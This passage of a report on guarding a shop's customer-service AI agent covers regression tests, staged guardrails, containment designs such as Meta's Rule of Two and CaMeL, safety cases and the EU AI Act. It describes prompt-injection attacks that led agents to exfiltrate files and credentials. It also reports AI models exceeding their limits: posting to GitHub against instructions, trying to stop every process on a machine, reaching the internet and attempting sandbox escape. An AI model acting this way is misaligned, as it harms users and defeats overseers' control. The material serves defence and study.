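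The repeated question about order numbers is by far the most frequent failure. If the random sessions are typical, it happened about 5,600 times in the month. The two failures at the bottom are the most severe, and each turned up once.

The flagged sessions alone would have put the two moderate failures in a misleading order. Customers waiting for money complain, so 19 false promises about refunds appeared there, but customers given the wrong deadline don't know it yet. The wrong deadline was more common in the random sessions, with five cases against two, which scale to about 2,000 and 800 for the month. Those counts are too small for the shop to rely on the exact ratio.

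The email to the former partner is the best argument for reading traces. The customer had explained that she had moved out and that her former partner could still open the inbox on her account. When she asked where her parcel was, the agent emailed the delivery details to that inbox. The records tool had opened only her record, and the email tool had sent the message only to the address on her account, so both guardrails worked as the engineers intended. They were very unlikely to have listed this case before launch.

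### An order for adding guardrails

Published advice on priorities is short. Huo and colleagues tell teams to rank user reports by frequency and business impact, and Anthropic suggests ranking by user impact. Neither explains how to rank a frequent, mild failure against a severe one that has happened once. The order below is a synthesis of their advice and the argument for putting severity first.

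1. Guard against a severe failure or near miss at once, even if it has happened only once.
2. Guard against variants of that failure.
3. Guard against frequent failures of moderate severity.
4. Guard against rare, minor failures if there is time left.

A near miss counts as severe if its consequence would have been severe. The email tool blocked the agent from sending the customer's record to the address in the delivery note, so nobody was harmed. But the agent had followed an instruction that an outsider typed into an order, and next time the instruction might involve a refund, which the email rule doesn't cover. This risk moves a classifier for injected instructions to the top of the shop's list.

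The other severe failure needs a change on the same day. The engineers remove home addresses and phone numbers from every email the agent sends, and customers can sign in to see those details. The rule is blunt and slightly inconveniences thousands of people, but it takes only an hour to write.

Next the engineers look for variants, other ways the agent could reveal where a customer lives to somebody who reads the inbox. The new rule already covers refund confirmations and cancellation notices, but not an email that names the collection point around the corner from her new flat. The engineers are imagining failures again, which Husain and Shankar might object to, but they are starting from one that really happened, and they can stop when a variant would need a different cause. It also makes sense to search straight away, while the case is fresh in their minds.

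Several of the remaining failures don't need a guardrail. hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025) recommends correcting the prompt first, because many teams discover that they never told the model about the preference it isn't following. The shop can add an instruction to look for the order number in earlier messages and to reply in the customer's language. It can correct the postage calculation in a day. The false promises about refunds happen because the refund tool returns "accepted" even when the refund is waiting for approval. Changing that word to "pending" should prevent most of them.

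The agent still gives the wrong return deadline after the engineers clarify the prompt, so they add a guardrail. They would prefer a fixed rule if they can write one. According to hamel.dev, simple checks take little work to build and maintain, while a language model that judges output needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance.

### Turning each failure into a test

Before building the guardrail, the engineers turn the failure into a regression test, which checks that a fixed problem doesn't come back. They can take about five cases from each of the seven groups, for a total of about 35 tests, which is within Anthropic's range of 20 to 50. The two severe failures have only one real case each, so the other four cases for each have to be variants of the real one.

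Anthropic says two experts should independently agree on whether a result passes such a test. It also says the test should usually check the result, not the route the agent took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. For the shop, this means checking whether an email left the system and what it contained, whatever the agent claimed to have done.

Tests also need to cover both cases where a behavior is right and cases where it is wrong. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions where the model should search, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A team that tests only the first kind can end up with a model that searches for everything. At the shop, a test in which a refund is pending needs to be paired with one in which the refund has gone through. Otherwise,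 the engineers could pass by making the agent call every refund pending.

Passing a test once doesn't prove much, because the agent can behave differently on the next run. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The shop should therefore run each test repeatedly and expect regression tests to pass almost every time.

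When a test fails, someone should read the trace before changing the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the benchmark, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. With a corrected benchmark and a less restrictive agent setup, the model scored 95%.

### Recording, confirming and then blocking

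A new guardrail can do damage if it starts blocking harmless replies on its first day. According to hamel.dev, teams treat false positives as bugs in the live product, keep versions of their guardrail rules and log every time one fires. Kachuee and colleagues' software chooses one of four responses to each event: allow the action, send the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block. The idea of moving a new guardrail through similar responses in stages over several weeks is this report's synthesis, and no study cited here has tested it.

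The first stage is observe-only mode, where the guardrail runs on live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. Suppose the shop's new check compares every return deadline in a reply with the policy for that item. About 3,000 sessions a week mention a deadline, and the check flags 620 of them in the first week.

The staff read 100 of the flagged replies and find that 73 are wrong. They also read 100 of the replies that passed the check and find that two are wrong. Scaling up from these samples, they estimate that the check caught about 450 wrong deadlines, missed about 50 and flagged about 170 correct replies, which gives a false-negative rate of about 10% and a false-positive rate of about 7%. The estimate of how many wrong deadlines it missed is rough because it depends on two replies.

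Most of the false alarms occur because the shop extends its deadlines over Christmas and nobody had added the extension to the table that the check uses. After the engineers add it, they run the check on a new week of traffic, since a correction will look good on the cases that prompted it. Kachuee and colleagues likewise used separate data to check each revision they made to their guardrails' prompts in response to failures. In the shop's new week, the false alarms fall to about 40.

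In the second stage, the guardrail holds each flagged reply until a staff member confirms or corrects it. At about 490 flags a week and half a minute each, this takes 35 minutes a day. Staff release about 8% of the held replies unchanged. Their decisions give the engineers more labelled examples. The stage should be short, so that it ends before staff start to ignore the prompts.

The third stage is blocking. The shop might let the guardrail block replies once staff release fewer than one in ten of those it holds, because a false positive only makes the customer wait a few more seconds while the agent writes another reply. A guardrail that blocks refunds should meet a much stricter standard, since a false positive would leave a customer with a valid claim without the money.

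This process takes at least three weeks, which is far too long to leave a severe failure unguarded. For severe failures, the shop should instead start with a blunt block, as it did with the home addresses. It can then test a more precise guardrail behind the block in observe-only mode, and relax the block once the replacement works.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case of starting strict and relaxing later. OpenAI gave some of its own staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and observed behaviour that its tests before deployment had not captured.

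In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The competition's instructions called for a submission on the public website GitHub, and the model posted there, despite restrictions that should have prevented it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The post did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't take the information back.

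After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It then made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents, and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour in real use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, because its models had been worse at this as sessions grew longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole session so far, where earlier controls had mostly judged one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
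- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the model had done.

OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards in the several weeks since. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning the system to interrupt people less often.

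The order of events is close to what supporters of learning from use recommend, with the important addition that OpenAI paused the model rather than leave it running while it collected more examples. It could stop because the users were its own employees. A shop that switches off its agent in December still has 20,000 customers a week to answer, so it should decide before launch who would take over.

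The evidence that the repair worked is thin. OpenAI gives no counts for the replay and acknowledges that a replayed model won't necessarily attempt the same thing again. OpenAI also rated the severity of the misses itself. In one of them, the model tried to stop every process it could on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. This may well have been harmless on that machine. But if OpenAI based its rating on the command having failed, the rating is too low, because the same command could succeed next time.

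A monitor that reads whole sessions would also be useful at the shop, where so far only the refund rules take more than one action into account.

### Changes that reopen the launch list

Usage data covers only the agent and users that produced it. When either changes, the shop may face severe failures that couldn't have appeared in last month's traces, so it has to return to the launch list and reassess the worst outcomes. Four kinds of change should trigger this review automatically.

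A new tool is the clearest example of a change that can defeat an existing guardrail. Suppose the shop lets the agent change the email address on an account. This raises the number of tools from five to six and the number of pairs from ten to 15. One of the new pairs defeats the guardrail on the email tool, which sends messages only to the address on the account. An agent that can change that address can send messages anywhere.

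New permissions can have the same effect without a new tool. If the shop lets the agent issue refunds of up to $300 without staff approval, instead of $100, the hourly cap of 40 refunds would allow a loss of $12,000 an hour, which is above the shop's $10,000 threshold.

A new group of users can change what an existing rule allows. If the shop starts selling to businesses, several employees may share one account. The records tool would still open only the signed-in customer's record, but that record might now include a colleague's home address.

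A new model can behave differently with the same tools. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while its long-running model often kept trying. Anthropic recommends rerunning automated tests after every model upgrade, and the shop should do this. But the shop's regression tests come from the old model's failures, so the engineers also need to try new attacks on the new model before it serves customers.

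User groups can also change without any decision by the shop. Customers who get decent advice from the agent on washing wool might start asking about allergies to the dye. Tirupathi and colleagues built a monitor for this drift that compares incoming messages with the use the team described before launch. Their best method, which scored each message against written criteria, correctly classified 86% of invented messages about software development. When they simply asked a language model whether each message was relevant, it answered yes every time, so the shop shouldn't rely on that kind of question.

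## The case for restricting what the agent can do before adding filters

The shop's email tool could send only to the address on the account, so no classifier had to recognise the attack in the delivery note. This approach is called containment, and the limit holds whatever the agent decides. Supporters of containment think engineers should first ask which powers the agent can do without, then build filters only for the harm it could still do.

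### Why supporters don't want to rely on detection

Every classifier misses something. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code, its coding agent, misses about 17% of overeager actions. On a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, one of the company's models, succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5% or 6% when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. That failure rate would be acceptable for blocking off-topic questions, but not for preventing a leak of the customer database.

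Some attacks also give a classifier nothing to detect. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked routine, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did this in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, it didn't look suspicious to defences that judge actions by what the user wants. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing request.

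The same limits also protect against accidents. If the connection the PocketOS agent found had lacked permission to delete data, the database would have survived.

Engineers should look for what OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can do before another independent decision is required. The shop can work this out from the agent's permissions, without guessing how likely the agent is to do it. Guessing likelihood is the least reliable part of ranking failures before launch.

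### Six ways to limit an agent

Least privilege means giving the agent only the tools and data its task requires. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for companies that deploy agents. The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it can decide what to do. The shop can reduce the agent's action-space without changing its autonomy.

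For example, the agent can tell a customer where a parcel is without knowing the customer's home address. If the records tool had never returned addresses, the agent couldn't have emailed one to the inbox that a customer's former partner could read. The engineers could have prevented that failure without foreseeing it, by asking whether the agent needed addresses.

The agent should also have separate credentials, so that it never acts under a staff account. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover one task and stay outside the text the model reads. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, leaves the user's passwords in the computer's keychain and gets a restricted token for each session. That token can be revoked without affecting the user's access. At the shop, each session could get a token that opens one customer's record and expires when the chat ends.

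Isolation means running the agent, or the code it writes, where it can't reach other systems. Anthropic uses a temporary container on its own servers for code in its chat app, a restricted process on the developer's computer for Claude Code, and a virtual machine for Cowork, whose users are less likely to understand the commands they would be approving. The shop's agent runs no code, so it mainly needs to keep sessions separate.

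Isolation has to start before the agent processes anything from an untrusted folder. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder, but it used to read the folder's settings before asking. An attacker could put a command in those settings, and it would run before the user had answered. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it processes the settings.

Network limits restrict where the agent can send data, usually through a list of approved destinations. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's servers for the product to work. Someone showed that a file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent then uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, which the network check allowed because the destination was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own token. If the shop approves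 its email provider's address, it needs a similar check on which account the agent is using.

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can move, but it doesn't ensure that the payments are appropriate. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a new contract.

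The last measure is to replace an irreversible action with one that people can undo. Cowork can let the agent read and change files in a folder but not delete them. The shop could pay refunds the next morning instead of immediately, and put a cancelled order on hold before releasing the stock. Reading can't be made reversible this way. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message does not undo the agent's access to sensitive records, which could still leak by another permitted route.

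### Meta's Rule of Two

A team that has to decide which powers to withhold could start with Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In the meantime, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
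- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

In Meta's example, an assistant manages someone's inbox, and an attacker sends it a spam email with instructions to collect private messages and forward them to him. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties. The developer can prevent it by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, giving it no private data, or having a person check its drafts.

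The shop's agent has all three properties. If it stopped reading free text from customers, it would be little better than a menu, and without order data it couldn't handle a refund. That leaves the third property to restrict. Under Meta's rule, sending email only to trusted recipients can be enough, so it helps that the shop's agent can email only the account address. Refunds and cancellations still need a person's approval or another reliable check.

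The rule is easy to remember and apply, but it covers only prompt injection. Meta says it doesn't address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. The PocketOS agent could have satisfied the rule and still deleted the database, since the founder's account of the incident includes no untrusted input. A team that used the rule as its only test would miss that kind of failure.

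### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted data without letting that data choose the agent's actions. It splits the work between two language models, for example when a customer asks for a refund on the torn coat and an email confirming it.

1. The first model sees the customer's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the shop's data. It writes a short program that looks up the order, issues the refund and sends the email.
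2. The second model reads untrusted text, such as the delivery note, and extracts the details the program needs. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call it checks the shop's policies, which might forbid sending an email to an address taken from a delivery note.

An instruction in the delivery note can't add a step, because the first model finished the program before the second one read the note. However, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and the shop's users are customers who may be lying. It wouldn't stop a customer from talking the agent into a refund, so the shop would still need its refund rules.

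*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) measured how much useful work CaMeL prevents by running 112 industrial maintenance tasks with and without it on each agent. In these tasks, one agent delegates to four others.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | −21.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | −5.4 |
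| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | −20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | −43.8 |

The average loss is 21.6 points. GPT-5.5's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but Fable 5's is not, so a strong model doesn't guarantee a small loss. Most failures happened because the CaMeL agent finalized its program too early. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in an order can look up something else, while a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it.

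Other measurements vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with attacks hidden in some of the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks on the same benchmark but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, against 59 for the paper's own system. The figure of 29 may be too low, because the test required changes to CaMeL's code and the paper was comparing CaMeL with its own design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports keeping at most 57% of the performance of leading models for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as for an undefended agent on the median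 AgentDojo task.

The security benefit also depends on the model. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut successful attacks from an average of 12.9% to 0.2%. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and adding CaMeL reduced the share of harmless tasks the model completed from 86.6% to 73.2%. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might well have succeeded. In every attack that got past CaMeL, one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another agent, which then treated the text as trusted. A modified version of CaMeL that keeps instructions and data separate between agents stopped these attacks too.

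The shop probably shouldn't use CaMeL for its launch. Its five tools already allow simple limits on recipients and amounts, which reduce task completion far less than CaMeL does. CaMeL makes more sense for an agent that reads a lot of outside text and has tools too varied for such limits.

### What a refund cap and a delay do to the launch list

Two changes to the tools can move two of the launch list's four failures below the shop's line.

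The first restriction is a refund cap. The agent can refund at most $100 per order and $9,000 per day, and staff handle all other refunds. If refunds of up to $100 total about $6,000 on an ordinary day, the agent will rarely reach the daily limit.

The second is a delay that holds refunds and cancellations in a queue until a member of staff looks at the totals each morning and releases them. Until then, the shop keeps the money and reserves the stock, and a customer can undo a cancellation.

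If somebody posts online in the evening a trick for getting refunds, 90 refunds of $100 will use up the cap. In the morning, staff see a full queue and stop the payments. If they release the payments without looking, the loss is $9,000, compared with the $36,000 the engineers feared. Mass cancellations would also be hard to miss. If there are usually about 30 a day, it would take another 56 to pass the $10,000 line. A few wrong cancellations each day could still go unnoticed, so this check works best against sudden failures.

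The original guardrails for refunds and cancellations would have taken about 16 of the engineers' 30 days. At the same average of four days each, the cap and the delay take eight. The engineers could spend the time saved on the classifier for injected instructions. They should still add the rule that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, but the launch no longer has to wait for it.

The restrictions delay honest customers, who get their money a day later and have to wait for staff if an attacker has already used up the cap.

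The other two failures remain on the list. The shop can remove addresses from the records tool and restrict whom the agent can email, but it can't recall an email that contains something private. Queueing emails would help much less than queueing refunds, because a leaked detail doesn't change any total, so somebody would have to read every message to find it. Fixed templates would prevent most harmful emails, but the agent could no longer answer unusual questions by email.

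Dangerous advice to a customer in distress is even harder to contain, because the agent gives it in an ordinary reply, which a customer-service agent must be able to send. The classifier that passes such sessions to staff therefore stays at the top of the list.

### Widening permissions in stages

A team can lift these restrictions over time. With staged autonomy, the agent starts with few permissions and gets more as evidence builds up that it uses them well. The team adds the guardrails each new permission needs when it grants that permission.

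IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, because a team can't anticipate every risk. It describes four levels of human involvement, which the shop could apply to refunds as follows. The conditions are illustrative.

| IMDA's level | What the agent may do | What the shop needs before moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Draft replies and refunds, which staff check | Staff rarely correct the drafts |
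| Agent and human collaborate | Reply alone, but ask staff before every refund | Staff reject few refunds, and the cap and delay pass their tests |
| Agent operates, human approves | Refund up to $100 alone | The injection classifier works in observe-only mode and then in blocking mode |
| Agent operates, human observes | Refund up to $300 alone, while staff read a sample | This is the highest level |

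If the shop begins with 5% of its traffic, the agent will handle 1,000 sessions a week and propose about 100 refunds. After four weeks, staff will have checked about 400 refunds, of which policy would forbid about four. Checking 400 refunds is enough to find a common problem, but four forbidden ones are too few to show that the agent can recognise them. The shop should therefore keep the daily cap at every level. With the cap in place, raising the limit on one order from $100 to $300 doesn't increase the shop's maximum daily loss.

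This approach has some support from practice. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, Singapore's government technology agency introduced coding agents in phases to monitor risks as use grew. People also widen permissions without a plan. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

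Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, and advises against rules that require approval for every action. That seems reasonable for code, which a developer can test before using it. It suits refunds less well, because the customer may have the money before anyone steps in. The study also doesn't show that users had good reason to trust the agent more. They may have got tired of the prompts or changed a default setting they disliked. A team using staged autonomy should write down its conditions for each increase in autonomy beforehand, so that a few weeks without problems don't count as enough evidence on their own.

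### The objection that people will switch it off

Critics of containment say that isolation takes a lot of effort to maintain and that people turn it off when it blocks useful work. The team then has neither the isolation nor the filters it could have built instead.

Anthropic's Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only its code execution inside. It also moved out some local tools that broke when the machine was updated. Corporate security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

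Supporters can reply that a good boundary lets people interrupt the agent less. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and change those in its workspace but denies it network access by default. Anthropic also argues that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed much more widely than one that can change live data. The team can also make it impossible for users to switch the limits off. The original version of Cowork had no component that could grant an exception, while in Claude Code a process outside the sandbox can still let a command run without it.

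The reply is convincing for an agent with a few well-defined tools, such as the shop's, but weaker for a general-purpose agent, because each limit removes some of what people bought it to do.

Maintenance can take less work if the team avoids building its own controls. In Anthropic's products, widely used isolation software held up, but an approved-destination check that the company wrote itself failed. The shop should use its payment provider's limits if they are good enough.

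Customers can't switch off the refund cap, but the shop's managers can, and they will want to raise it in January, when Christmas returns push ordinary refunds past $9,000 a day. Raising it to $15,000 would put forbidden refunds back above the acceptable level. Hiring temporary staff to approve the extra refunds would cost more but keep the cap in place.

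## The case for demanding evidence of safety before launch

The shop's managers choose how much of the shop's own money to risk when they set a refund cap, but the customer whose new home address reached her former partner's inbox didn't choose the risk she faced. When a developer relies on use to reveal problems, early failures harm people like her, and sometimes people who have never dealt with the shop. Supporters of demanding evidence first conclude that a developer should show that the remaining risk is acceptable before it launches, and should wait if it can't.

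David Robinson made this argument about OpenAI when he resigned in October 2026, after three and a half years there in which he oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports his complaint that OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures". It also reports his view that AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

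Robinson was worried about systems that could become smarter than people, but his point about who bears the harm from mistakes also applies to a shop that uses a refund agent. The shop should need much less evidence of safety than the developer of such a system or the operator of a nuclear plant.

### A safety case for the refund tool

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case has a claim about what is safe and under what conditions, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects the two. Teams can easily skip the argument. If the refund tool passes 500 tests, the team still has to explain why those tests cover the ways it could lose money.

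The claim can allow for some things to go wrong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. The shop has already set its limit at $10,000, so it could claim, "While the agent serves our own customers with its current five tools, forbidden refunds can't cost us more than $10,000 before staff notice." The table assumes the cap of $100 per order and $9,000 per day, and the queue that staff release each morning.

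| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can't exceed either cap | Test refunds just over each limit all fail | Two refunds requested in the same second both pass, because neither counts the other |
| No money leaves until staff release it | Test refunds stay in the queue overnight | The payment provider releases old refunds automatically |
| Staff notice a sudden flood | Engineers fill the queue with dummy refunds without warning, and staff stop the payments | Staff release the queue as usual |
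| Staff notice a slow trickle | Staff check 20 random refunds against the policy every day | They approve forbidden refunds that engineers have planted |
| The agent can't pay by another route | A list of every credential it can reach | One credential also opens the payment provider's website |

The daily sample is necessary because $500 a day in forbidden refunds wouldn't stand out in a total of about $6,000, yet would reach the $10,000 threshold in 20 days.

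Writing this down also reveals a flaw in the shop's plan. If nobody works at weekends, three days of refunds can build up by Monday morning, and someone who releases them without checking them could pay out $27,000. The claim is false until somebody checks the queue on Saturdays and Sundays.

The case is short because it doesn't depend on how often a customer could fool the agent. A case covering the failure at the top of the launch list, dangerous advice to a customer in distress, would be much harder to write. It would depend on how many messages from distressed customers the classifier misses, and before launch the shop can test it only on invented messages.

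People who want to launch usually write the safety case, so someone else should look for flaws in it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, hired the engineering firm Edge Case to review its safety case. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the firm spent three months reviewing the structure of the argument and a sample of the evidence, and found the case well structured and actively maintained. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Aurora says he had no influence on the findings. The shop doesn't have three months for a review, but it could give an engineer from another team a day to look for defeaters missing from the table.

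### OpenAI's pauses and its September proposal

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together during a cybersecurity test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results on the tasks it attempts. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

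On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). It also shelved a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

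OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

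The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, have models attack the environments meant to hold them, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The shop could copy this rule by switching off the refund tool when an alert goes unanswered overnight.

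The proposal covers training but not deployment, so it doesn't say when a developer may launch a model. OpenAI addressed that in November, when it described an internal safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before outsiders get it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company's leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendations. OpenAI has said it intends to involve external organisations, but for now it judges its own safety cases.

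Both pauses also came after an incident, although the August pause was partly a response to early test results suggesting that another model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Stopping a model quickly is useful but doesn't replace evidence gathered beforehand. OpenAI can now halt a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of a stop command, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds.

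### What Articles 9 and 72 of the EU AI Act require

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9*, in the text consolidated as at 27 July 2026, requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life and has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
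2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring after launch.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step.

The provider probably has to act on risks that only monitoring reveals, even though the fourth step doesn't explicitly mention them. It has to review and update the whole process regularly, and a risk it has found through monitoring is a known risk at the next review.

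The measures must leave a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The article sets no numerical limit for this risk, but it does set an order for the measures, which is close to what supporters of containment recommend. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information and training they need.

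Providers must also test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. A threshold chosen after testing can make almost any result look acceptable. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. A developer that chose its threshold after seeing such a figure could set it at 2% and pass.

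Article 72 covers the monitoring that feeds the third step. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, it requires a provider's monitoring system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the technology and its risks. Waiting for complaints would probably not be enough. The provider must also include a written monitoring plan in its technical documentation. Under *Article 72* as amended, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance that includes a template.

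The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's purpose decides whether these articles apply. High-risk systems are either certain regulated products and their safety components, or systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness.

The shop's agent probably belongs to neither group. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that a system meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation has no safety function. This covers only safety components, so the shop still has to check its agent against Annex III. If the shop began selling coats on credit and let the agent assess which customers could afford the instalments, the agent would probably become high-risk.

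High-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, as Leaseurope, a trade association, explains. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. A company that launches an agent in early 2027 to screen job applicants will therefore not yet have any duty under Article 9.

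One new rule applies sooner and isn't limited to high-risk systems. From 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the Act bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems where such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The Omnibus lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards. If the shop added a tool that shows customers wearing its coats, it would need to prevent this misuse before launch, regardless of where it had ranked that failure.

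### The case for gradual release

Critics of strict evidence requirements argue that much of the evidence doesn't exist until people use the system. OpenAI makes this case in its July account of the long-running model, saying that test conditions never perfectly match real use and no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In its September guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds that block further work, presumably because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers.

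In the shop's own example, the leaked address, a safety case written before launch would have cited the email tool's limit on recipients, and a reviewer might well have accepted it.

Waiting also costs money. OpenAI says its stricter security has meant "great cost and delays" for its research, and that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. A developer that waits alone may fall behind competitors that don't. In November 2026, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

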